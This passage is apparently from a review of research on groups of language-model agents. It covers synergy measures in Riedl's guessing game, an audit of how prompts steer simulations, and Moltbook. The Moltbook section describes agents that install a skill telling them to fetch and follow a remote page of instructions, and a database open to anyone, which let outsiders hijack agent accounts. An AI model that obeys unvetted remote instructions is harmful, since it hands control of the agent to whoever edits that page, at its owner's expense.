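Baumann and Starnini say the general agreement was expected, because these agents base their decisions only on the post, *m* and *k*, and the table covers all three. The agreement therefore mainly tests the measurements and the cascade theory. The exception is puzzling for the same reason, though sampling error in the table might explain it. Agents with memories and distinct characters would need a much larger table, and this one already took about two million queries per post.

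### Whether prediction makes a pattern less collective

Even when measurements of one agent can predict a population's behaviour, interaction between agents may still matter, depending on what was measured. For Claude groups discussing the flat Earth, the opinion of one isolated agent predicts the final mean without any information about who talked to whom. For the cascades, the measurement is how an agent responds to other agents, and the prediction also requires the network and the number of initial sharers. Without contact between agents, the post would not spread beyond those that first shared it. The cascade is therefore collective, even though an equation can replace the step-by-step simulation that Bedau's weak emergence requires.

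A prediction from single agents can also depend on something that exists only in the group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how likely an agent is to choose option A when A leads by *m*, the difference between the two options' shares:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big[1+\tanh(\beta m)\big]$$

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it describes how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose A leads by 75 percent to 25, so that *m* is 0.5. An agent with β = 0.9 chooses A 71 percent of the time and one with β = 1.1 does so 75 percent of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart. But in a large group, the lead gradually disappears when β = 0.9, while it persists when β = 1.1 because 75 percent support leads 75 percent of agents to choose A. The tipping point at β = 1 comes from feedback within the group, and a single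 agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly there. For most of the models they tested, β also fell as groups grew, so a measurement from a small group could wrongly place a large group above the tipping point.

Some predictions of agents' opinions fail if they ignore the agents' neighbours. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents that had friendly and unfriendly contacts. For three of the four language models, an equation with no social influence predicted agents' next opinions about as well as chance. An equation with separate weights for the two kinds of contact was 75 to 86 percent accurate, on a measure that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged opinions.

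Repeated runs of the same group, with the same question and network, often ended differently. El and colleagues could therefore predict the frequency of each kind of outcome more accurately than the outcome for a particular group.

Probine and colleagues may have predicted so well without data on neighbours because they were mostly predicting a group's overall opinion, whereas El and colleagues were predicting individual agents. The model's prior could determine how the average opinion moves, while the neighbours determine which agents change sides.

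## A group guessing game: testing whether agents complement one another

Agents that run on the same model agree easily, so agreement is weak evidence that they are adjusting to one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) therefore uses a game that agents usually lose if they all do the same thing. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

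Suppose the target is 104 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 10 and 11, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 90, 100 and 110. After that, the group can only swing between 100 and 110. To win, the agents have to guess different numbers; for example, six could stay at 10 while four move to 11. People who play this game develop specialised roles that complement one another.

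Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona condition added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents with characters were also told to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses "to complement the group". These agents were therefore told to do what Riedl was looking for, but they still had to do it without seeing one another.

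### Information that only a pair carries

Riedl looked for complementary behaviour with tools from information theory. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The unit is the bit, which is what one learns from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) split the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

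$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

The redundant part (Red) is available from either source alone, each unique part (Un) is available from only one of the sources, and the synergistic part (Syn) is available only from both together.

The standard example of synergy is "exclusive or". Two fair coins are tossed, and *Y* is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict *Y*, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but the two together determine *Y*. They therefore provide one bit of information about *Y*, all of it synergy. If *Y* copied the first coin instead, the bit would be unique to that coin. If the two coins always landed the same way and *Y* copied them, the bit would be redundant.

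Ordinary mutual information gives only three numbers (one for each source alone and one for both together), which can't determine four unknowns, so redundancy needs its own definition. Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources give about each outcome of *Y*, then average over the outcomes. The other three parts follow by subtraction.

### Two measures

Riedl recorded each agent's guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, *X*, and the group's error as *V*. The "practical criterion" comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It compares how well the group's error predicts the next error with the sum of what the individual guesses predict:

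$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive Ψ establishes synergy, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive. If ten agents all carry the same bit, the formula subtracts it ten times. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding back *n* − 1 times the information shared by all *n* parts of the system. Without the correction, the criterion can easily miss synergy among agents that share a model and receive the same feedback.

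The other measure takes two agents at a time and asks what their current guesses reveal about both of their next guesses, *T*:

$$\mathrm{Syn}_{ij}=I(X_i,X_j;T)-I(X_i;T)-I(X_j;T)+\mathrm{Red}_{ij}$$

A group of ten has 45 pairs, and Riedl used the median.

This measure of synergy can be positive even when the agents have no connection. Suppose two agents never interact and each always repeats its own last guess, with high and low equally likely. Together, their current guesses give two bits about *T*, and each alone gives one. The redundancy is also one bit under Williams and Beer's definition, because each agent provides one bit about every outcome, even though the two bits concern different agents. The synergy is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. A positive score therefore means little until one compares it with surrogate data, which are recorded data shuffled to destroy one kind of dependence.

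### Shuffling identities and shifting time

Suppose agent A guesses 12, 8, 12, 8 while agent B guesses 8, 12, 8, 12, so their guesses always total 20. Shuffling identities randomly reassigns the guesses within each round. The total stays at 20, but neither agent alternates reliably any more. The shuffle therefore removes stable individual roles while preserving the group's overall behaviour.

A time shift moves each agent's series by a different number of rounds. If B's series moves by one round, both agents guess 12 in one round and 8 in the next, for totals of 24 and 16. Each agent keeps its own pattern of guesses, but the two no longer compensate for each other.

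Riedl's main text describes the time surrogate this way, but the appendix describes a different procedure, which cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together. This reordering keeps agents aligned within each round, so every total in the example would still be 20, but it removes part of each agent's dependence on its own past. If the appendix is right, agents with habits of their own but no connection to each other could score higher than the surrogate data.

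### Results by condition and model

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups won, but they did on the information measures. Riedl also tested how well the guesses of three agents (a triplet) predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best two of them.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
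| Practical criterion above surrogate data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplets predict the next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Triplets beat the best pair | p = 0.026 | No clear gain | No clear gain |

Agents that had to think about the others showed less pairwise synergy than the rest. Their groups became more predictable, but a third agent added no information beyond the best pair, a state Riedl calls "robust but informationally redundant". Riedl still concludes that only this condition produced complementary behaviour directed at the goal, partly because its agents differed most consistently in how high they guessed or how fast they changed. Agents must differ consistently to complement one another, but consistent differences alone do not show that they do.

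Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The last two columns show p-values combined across all of a model's groups.

| Model | Won: plain | Won: persona | Won: thinking about others | Practical criterion | Pairwise synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | p = 1.000 | p < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | p = 0.015 | p < 0.001 |
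| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | p = 0.662 | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | p = 0.0002 | p < 0.001 |

Pairwise synergy was significant even for Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups mostly swung between too high and too low until the game ended. Gemini's groups won most often but failed the combined test on the practical criterion. A separate test of their median score did find an effect in both persona conditions. Qwen3's agents sometimes repeated the same reasoning, unable to work out how 8 could be too low and 9 too high, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept changing their answer.

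Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether GPT-4.1 groups won, but groups did better when both were high (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds because losing groups play longer and have more time to develop synergy. Riedl also reweighted the data to account for the 23 percent of games that ended sooner. The third prompt may have helped groups win by raising synergy, but the estimated effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

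### How 3.5 percent can become overwhelming

Only about 21 of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups (3.5 percent) individually beat their surrogate data on the practical criterion with p below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and in each condition.

Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

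By chance, *F* should be about twice the number of groups, *k*. Many p-values that are not significant individually can push it far higher. If 200 groups each had p = 0.18, their combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The 21 significant groups cannot account for the result by themselves. With 200 shuffles per group, the smallest p-value a group should receive is 1/201. If all 21 had that value and the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, *F* would be about 1,198, almost exactly the 1,200 expected by chance. The other groups must therefore have had lower p-values than an even spread would give. Riedl's figures suggest that they did, since more than three quarters of groups scored above the median of their own surrogate data.

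The way a program records p-values could also produce such a result. Some programs record p as 0 when no shuffle beats the real score, and a single zero makes *F* infinite. A histogram of the 600 p-values would show what produced the result. For Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3 percent of groups had p-values below 0.05, nearly the same share, but the combined p-value was 1, so most of the other p-values must have been high.

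The combined test is thus evidence of a small tendency across many groups, not of coordination in any particular group. A slightly wrong null model would also produce a small tendency, and Fisher's method would add up the same mismatch 600 times. When Riedl removed a steady time trend from each agent's guesses, the median excess over the surrogate data fell from 0.187 to 0.073, so trends had accounted for more than half of it.

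A group can also beat its surrogate data without Ψ itself being positive, which is what the proof by Rosas and colleagues requires. Riedl sorted all values into two bins, so *V* carries at most one bit and Ψ cannot exceed 1. One group's Ψ exceeded that of its surrogate data by 4.9, so the surrogate data must have scored below −3.8.

### Short games and small coalitions

Short games make all of these estimates unreliable. Two unrelated agents that toss coins for 15 rounds will on average appear to carry more than half a bit of information about their joint next moves, because some of the 16 possible combinations will by chance come up more often than expected. This inflates pairwise synergy but lowers the practical criterion, because the formula subtracts ten individual terms that each pick up a little false information.

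Riedl reduces the bias by using only two bins and adding half a count to every combination. Subtracting the surrogate score removes more of it, because short shuffled series have a similar bias. However, two bins can treat a guess just below the dividing line the same as one far below it. When Riedl used just the first ten rounds, the practical criterion was significant only for agents that had to think about the others (p = 0.028).

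Looking only at pairs and triplets can also miss effects that depend on larger groups. If an outcome depends on whether an even number of four coins land heads, knowing how any three landed doesn't help predict it. The practical criterion can in principle detect such effects, but it subtracts redundancy repeatedly, which may hide them.

### The same model hearing the same feedback

A common cause is harder to rule out. When ten copies of a model all receive the feedback "too high", most will lower their guesses, whether or not any of them considers the others. Shifting each agent's series in time destroys this alignment just as it would destroy deliberate coordination, so a result that beats the time-shifted surrogate could come from either.

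Even the practical criterion can be positive without any agent modelling another. Suppose eleven agents guess either high or low, and the majority decides whether the total is too high or too low. Each agent independently guesses the opposite of the last result 60 percent of the time. The group's result then carries 0.194 bits about the next result, and the individual guesses carry 0.016 bits each, or 0.177 in total. Ψ is therefore 0.017, small but positive. These agents influence one another through the feedback their guesses produce, but they are not dividing the work.

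To control for shared feedback, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of a simple program that halves the range exactly. After this subtraction, and with three bins instead of two, only the agents that had to think about the others showed pairwise synergy (p = 0.025, against 0.999 in the plain condition and 0.896 in the persona condition). Riedl takes this as a sign of true complementarity. But when Riedl removed a time trend instead, these agents were the only ones that did not show synergy (p = 0.991). Language models also don't halve exactly, so the subtraction does not remove any departures from halving that the agents share. A closer control would give agents the recorded feedback of another group, which their own guesses could not affect.

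The agents' written reasoning is better evidence that some of them considered the others. One chose 8 to cover the low side in case anyone else picked 9 or 10. But the prompt had asked for such reasoning, and one agent's attempt to complement the group doesn't mean the group succeeded.

Different models can also give similar outputs, so using them does not necessarily remove the common cause. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, which exchanged no messages. They collected 50 answers from each and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, a model's own answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen returned the same motto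 for a self-help page, word for word.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Jiang and colleagues mention that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests, and the revised paper says they are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, but there is no human baseline to show how similar their answers would be.

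Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a prompt can make answers more varied without any interaction. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 percent of classifiable answers. Riedl's personas could have a similar effect, since a cautious engineer and a bold artist may guess differently from the first round. Stable differences between such agents may therefore come from their prompts rather than from roles that developed during the game.

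### Should synergy define emergence?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general rule that a system's behaviour should be called emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They argue that people now use "emergence" and "synergy" for so many different things that their claims can't be compared or even properly disputed. A group may beat its members because they complement one another, or because several of them hold the same correct answer and errors cancel out. A performance score does not separate these cases, but splitting the information into redundancy and synergy is meant to do so.

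This would make claims easier to refute, but the mathematics of the split is not settled. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three requirements, each extending a basic property of ordinary information, cannot all hold even for two sources. With three sources, the parts can add up to more than the whole. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives the example of two independent coin flips and a third value that records whether they differ. The three together contain two bits, since any two determine the third, but the split produces three parts of one bit each.

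Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose, and recommend choosing one that suits the problem and checking the result with another. The choice can determine whether the test finds synergy. For example, the two agents that only repeat themselves would have a synergy of 0 instead of 1 under a definition in which unrelated agents share no information.

Their criterion also doesn't test whether interaction caused a pattern. Once a naming-game population has agreed on a letter, any one agent's choice reveals everyone's, so the convention is redundant even though interaction produced it. Some synergy might appear while the group is still deciding, but the finished convention would not meet the criterion. By contrast, Rosas and colleagues describe a system of ones and zeros whose parts don't interact, yet an odd count of ones tends to stay odd and an even count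 even. This system counts as emergent because the whole predicts its own future, although no single part predicts anything.

Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared experimental cues, dependence on an agent's own past, and small-sample bias before claiming synergy. They also warn that synergy in recorded data does not by itself support a causal claim. Yet they present the guessing game as confirming emergence. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment establishes that different prompts changed how the groups behaved. It is much less clear that the agents complemented one another, because all ten received the same feedback in every condition.

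## An audit of published simulations: what prompts and labels put in

Riedl ran the same guessing game under three prompts, so the effect of the wording was visible. An experimenter who uses only one prompt can't tell how much of the result came from the wording. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) looks for this problem across the field. Its first version, from September 2025, reviewed 39 papers that used language-model agents to simulate human groups. The current version covers 576 simulations from 350 papers.

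PIMMUR stands for six principles. The table gives the share of simulations that broke each one, excluding simulations whose papers did not report enough to judge.

| Principle | What it asks for | Broken by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 14.6% |
| Interaction | What one agent does affects what another sees or does | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | 16.5% |
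| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | A model cannot work out from the instructions what the experiment is about | 62.3% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about people, not only with a theory | 63.9% |

About 91 percent of the simulations broke at least one principle, and only 14 of the 576 clearly met all six. The auditors think the true figures are worse, because the missing prompts may contain further violations.

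Six recent models judged the simulations for minimal control and unawareness, and a simulation failed if at least three of them found a problem. For minimal control, each model read the prompts and the goal of the simulation, then looked for wording that could steer agents towards that goal. Finding such wording does not show that it did steer them, so the abstract's claim that 50.6 percent of prompts "pre-determined the outcome" is too strong.

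To test for unawareness, the auditors showed each model the original instructions, told it to forget them, and asked it to name the social phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. Every bargaining game that could be judged failed this test, but only one in eight open-ended agent societies did. The question reveals that there is an experiment, so the test measures what a model can work out when asked. As in the dispute over naming conventions, it remains unclear whether recognizing the phenomenon affects what agents do.

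The auditors also conclude that recognition rises as models improve, citing the older models' average of 50.8 percent in the first review. But the older models judged 39 papers and the newer ones judged 576 simulations, so the difference in recognition could come from the material.

### Two sentences about confirmation bias

To test how such violations affect results, the auditors reran five experiments under stricter conditions. One was the false-news simulation in *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The rerun used 30 agents with different ages and personalities, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave two of them a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked with three others, summarised the opinions it had heard and merged the summary into its long-term memory. The harness then gave the model the agent's long-term memory, previous opinion and character,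 and prompted it for a tweet, a reason, and a 1 for belief or a 0 for disbelief.

The original prompt also contained this instruction: "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency." A second sentence defined this as leaning towards information that fitted the agent's existing beliefs and doubting information that contradicted them. The auditors deleted both sentences and kept everything else the same. They ran each version three times on each of six news stories.

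With the instruction, 56.1 percent of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8 percent without it, or about 17 versus 10 agents in a population of 30. Agents given the instruction repeated it word for word in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while the others often asked for independent verification. When the story contradicted basic science, such as a claim that hurricanes cross the equator, nearly all the populations without the instruction rejected it unanimously within five rounds.

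The deleted sentences do not tell any agent to believe the news, and taken literally, they should make an initially doubtful agent even harder to convince. Someone reading the prompt could have seen that it was influencing the agents, but might well have guessed the wrong direction.

The result also weakened but didn't vanish. An average of ten agents still believed the story, far more than the two who started with it. Peers may not have persuaded the other believers, because the prompt itself named the story. Asking isolated agents whether they believed each story would have shown how many did so without hearing from peers.

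Chuang and colleagues had used a similar instruction, but they compared groups with and without it. Such an instruction is a legitimate experimental treatment if there is also a run without it. Its effect becomes an artifact when a researcher attributes it to the agents' own tendencies or to their interaction.

### Three more reruns

The telephone game is the other case where the auditors changed only the wording. Fifteen agents pass a message down a line, each in its own words. In the original experiment, the prompt told them to be as accurate as possible, and the researchers concluded that language models preserve messages well. In 100 chains run without that instruction, the messages drifted further from the original, so the instruction accounted for some of the accuracy. But the shorter prompt still asks agents to reword the message, which encourages drift, so its result should not be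 treated as the models' natural behaviour either.

The other reruns changed several things at once, so their results are harder to interpret. One concerned balance theory, which says that three people tend to settle into stable patterns, such as three friends or two friends with a common enemy. In the original, each agent read in its prompt who liked whom and answered whether its new opinion of another agent would be "negative or positive". In the rerun, agents had personalities, worked out the relationships from conversation and described their opinions freely. A program then scored each description as positive or negative, and far fewer trios reached balance than in the original.

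The agents may no longer have recognised the theory, but they also had less information, and the scoring program added errors. Each trio has six opinions, two per agent. If the program misread one opinion in ten, it would read all six correctly only 53 percent of the time, so a perfectly balanced trio would often look unbalanced.

The herd effect also weakened. The original prompt listed the answers that other agents had supposedly given to a multiple-choice question. In the rerun, the agent talked with peers whom the auditors had instructed to favour a particular answer, and it changed its answer much less often. The auditors take this as a sign that models are less easily influenced when they do not recognise the experiment. But an agent might also give less weight to a short conversation than to a list of eight identical answers, whether or not it recognises the experiment.

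### Names that attract friends

Wording can shape a result even when it doesn't instruct the agents, because a model may pick some labels more often than others. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grow a social network one agent at a time. Each newcomer saw a list of the existing members and chose a fixed number to connect with. The members had random three-character names, and the list appeared in a new order each time. The researchers varied whether the list showed how many connections each member had, and whether members kept their names.

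| | Members keep their names | Names reshuffled for every newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Connections shown | A handful of members have nearly all the links | Many members with few links, a few with very many |
| Connections hidden | Some members have far more links than others, regardless of age | Random network with no large hubs |

The network with fixed names and hidden connections is the most instructive. Newcomers saw only meaningless names, yet the result looked rather like a real online social network. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that agents spontaneously form one. The age of the hubs revealed the artifact. When popularity feeds on itself, early members have a head start, but here a late arrival could become a hub just as easily. GPT-3.5 favoured certain sequences of characters, and since every newcomer ran on the same model, this common cause led them all to favour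 the same members.

Reshuffling the names leaves the preference in place but stops its effect from accumulating on one agent. Suppose a network has 100 members and half of all newcomers link to whoever has a particular name. If the names are fixed, the member with that name gains about 500 links from the next 1,000 newcomers. If the names are reshuffled each time, each member has that name for about 10 newcomers and gains about 5 links from it. Members keep their connections through every reshuffle, so the effect of having many connections can still build up.

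With names reshuffled and connections shown, older members did have more links. The share of members with *k* links fell roughly as *k* to the power −1.93, close to the figure for Twitter. The chance of gaining a link was roughly proportional to the number a member already had:

$$\pi(k)\sim k^{\mu},\qquad \mu\approx 1$$

An exponent of 0 would mean that newcomers ignore popularity, and an exponent well above 1 would give nearly all the links to a few members. With fixed names, the preferences for popular members and for certain names reinforced each other and produced the extreme hubs in the first network.

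Renaming therefore rules out the names as the cause, but the prompt could still be responsible. The list gave only one meaningful fact about each member, its number of connections, so newcomers had little else to base their choice on. A further test would be to present the same numbers as seat numbers. If newcomers still chose members with high numbers, they would be responding to large numbers rather than to popularity.

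The auditors reran this experiment without the numbers. Each newcomer talked with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose friends from those impressions. This takes about 45,000 conversations per run with 300 agents, and would have taken about 3.1 million with the original 2,500. Some members still became heavily connected. In an earlier version of the paper, the auditors reported that their design fit the expected pattern better than the original did (R² of 0.93 against 0.56).

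This looks like the strongest confirmation among the five reruns, but the auditors had dropped the reshuffling of names. They describe the reshuffling as a way to imitate real networks, but it was a control for the model's preference for some names. They had also given every agent a personality, and a model may favour some personalities too. If all newcomers prefer the same friendly characters, hubs will form whether or not popularity itself attracts more links. Randomly reassigning the impressions among members for each newcomer would show whether the hubs depended on such preferences.

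### Four checks

**Paraphrase.** Rewording a prompt should not change a result that depends on its meaning. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They described the same payoff-maximising character in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, though the same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point. A result that passes this check is not an accident of phrasing, but the prompt may still have steered the agents towards it, since an instruction to show confirmation bias would presumably work in any wording.

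**Relabelling** means swapping the labels to see whether the result follows the label or the thing it stands for. If a small preference can build up over time, as in the growing network, the swap has to happen during the run.

**Removing the goal** means deleting any sentence that states or hints at the expected behaviour, then running the simulation again. It also helps to reverse the instruction, as the auditors did in the telephone game by asking for inaccurate messages. If the result follows the instruction in both directions, the experiment may mostly be measuring obedience. Some goals can't be deleted, because removing the payoffs from a game changes which game is being played. The claim should then say that the agents behave this way when they earn points for it.

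**Swapping the model** tests whether a result appears in other models. If it doesn't, the result may still be real, but it is a fact about the original model. Even when several models produce the same result, it could come from training data they share.

Researchers can also build some of these precautions into the design. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates AI providers under regulation, keeps words such as "gaming" and "exploitability" out of the agents' prompts and compares three families of models. Leaving out such words is sensible and takes little effort, but the models may still recognize the scenario.

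### Which claims need which principles

Asking agents anything exerts some control over them. In the guessing game in the previous section, some agents thought about others only after being instructed to. The auditors accept that some control is necessary. They allow a researcher to make agents selfish to study how selfish agents behave, but not to study how people in general share.

People also guess what experimenters want. The auditors cite Orne's 1959 work on hypnosis, in which the effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. The problem is easier to handle with people, because a researcher can compare those who guess with those who don't, whereas copies of one model are likely to guess alike. The auditors suggest using models trained only on texts that predate the experiments. Such models would differ from current ones in many other ways, so a different result would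 not by itself prove that recognising the experiment had been the cause.

All six principles are reasonable for claims about human societies, although how much memory or variety a simulation needs depends on the behaviour it imitates. The auditors state that the principles do not apply to research that only examines what a group of machines does. But they did not require studies to make claims about people to be included, and their sample contains work on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The 91 percent figure is therefore not the share of published claims that are unsound.

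Ferrarotti and colleagues want a "sociology of machines" that does not take theories of human society for granted. They treat what models bring from training as part of the subject, much as psychologists ask how much behaviour depends on the person and how much on the situation. From that point of view, identical agents are not a flaw if a company deploys thousands of copies of one model. Agents' recognising the experiment is a flaw only if the researcher wants to predict what they will do where there is no experiment to recognise. Memory is also optional, since each agent in the growing network made a single choice and the network carried the effects forward.

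The six principles do not require a run without interaction, which is needed to show that interaction caused a pattern. Smallville was one of only four simulations in the first review to meet all six, but its experimenters reported no such run.

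## Moltbook: were the agents or their owners writing?

The auditors could read the prompts behind many published simulations, but nobody can do that for Moltbook, because thousands of owners set up the agents themselves. Matt Schlicht opened the forum on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but only AI agents may write there. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, claimed to be conscious, declared humanity obsolete and proposed secret languages. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

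### How a post comes about

Most agents on the site run on OpenClaw, a free harness that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes how OpenClaw stores much of what shapes an agent in text files that the owner, and often the agent, can edit. SOUL.md describes the agent's character, MEMORY.md summarizes its past, and HEARTBEAT.md lists what to do whenever a timer activates it.

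To join Moltbook, an owner installs a "skill", a file of instructions from the site, and confirms ownership through an email and a post on X. Following the skill, the agent adds a visit to Moltbook to its HEARTBEAT.md file. The software developer Willison quoted the entry on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It tells the agent to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last check. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version with 30 minutes instead of four hours. On each visit the agent reads the feed, and the model's output determines whether the agent comments, posts or does nothing.

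People can influence a post at several points. An owner can tell the agent what to post, or write opinions and posting habits into its files and then leave it alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the result as closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor.

The people who write the shared files can also influence what agents post. The OpenClaw template for SOUL.md that Lewis found in 2026 begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggest topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents that start from the same few sentences could all write about their own nature without any owner asking for it and without reading one another's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by half when Moltbook redesigned its visiting instructions at the start of March.

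The content of the posts may also have come from the models' training. Willison thinks the agents were talking like machines in the science fiction they had learned from. Lewis points out that early posts about Moltbook itself could not have come from training data, because developers had finished training the models before the site existed. But the models could still have learned the older idea of a machine asking whether it is conscious from that data.

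### Owners and an open database

The cybersecurity company Wiz found more direct evidence of human involvement. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, which listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. A person could also post as an agent with a simple web request, and the site could not check whether a language model had written the text.

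Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but the people who ran the accounts did not necessarily write the posts. An owner with 88 agents is unlikely to type all their posts. Most registered agents probably never posted, since Zerhoudi and colleagues observed only about 121,000 active ones in the first 40 days.

For individual posts, the open database is the bigger problem, because until the early hours of 1 February an outsider could take over any agent's account or rewrite any existing post. An agent's name on a post from those first days is therefore weak evidence that the agent wrote it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

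In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people, although a person can give the puzzle to a model. Meta bought the site in March, and it is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with verified owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of agents with at least five posts or comments were no longer active by early March.

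### Reading authorship from timing

Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from their owners' by timing alone. An agent that a timer wakes should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, while an owner who steps in will do so at odd moments. To measure this, Li took the gaps *g* between an account's successive posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation:

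$$c=\frac{s}{\bar g},\qquad \bar g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar g)^2}$$

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation of 0. If the gaps between its posts are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, the mean is still four hours but the coefficient is 1.16. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified.

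Over fourteen days, Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 accounts, of which 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Li classified 15.3 percent of the scored accounts as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as in between, and concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### Uneven gaps without an owner

The timer determines when an agent visits, not when it posts. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly even intervals and posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits. The number of visits from one post to the next, *N*, then follows a geometric distribution:

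$$P(N=n)=(1-p)^{n-1}p,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac1p,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{p}$$

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

$$c=\sqrt{1-p}$$

The agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. If it posts on half of them, it scores 0.71. If it posts on one visit in ten, it scores 0.95, which is close to the human range even though nobody has intervened since it started. If the feed gave it more to respond to on some days than on others, the gaps between its posts would be even more uneven, and its score could easily exceed 1.0.

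Missing data have the same effect as skipped visits. Li collected 226,938 posts, while Lewis uses a collection of 290,251 from a slightly shorter period, so Li probably missed more than a fifth of the posts. If a crawler randomly misses 22 percent of a perfectly regular agent's posts, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.47.

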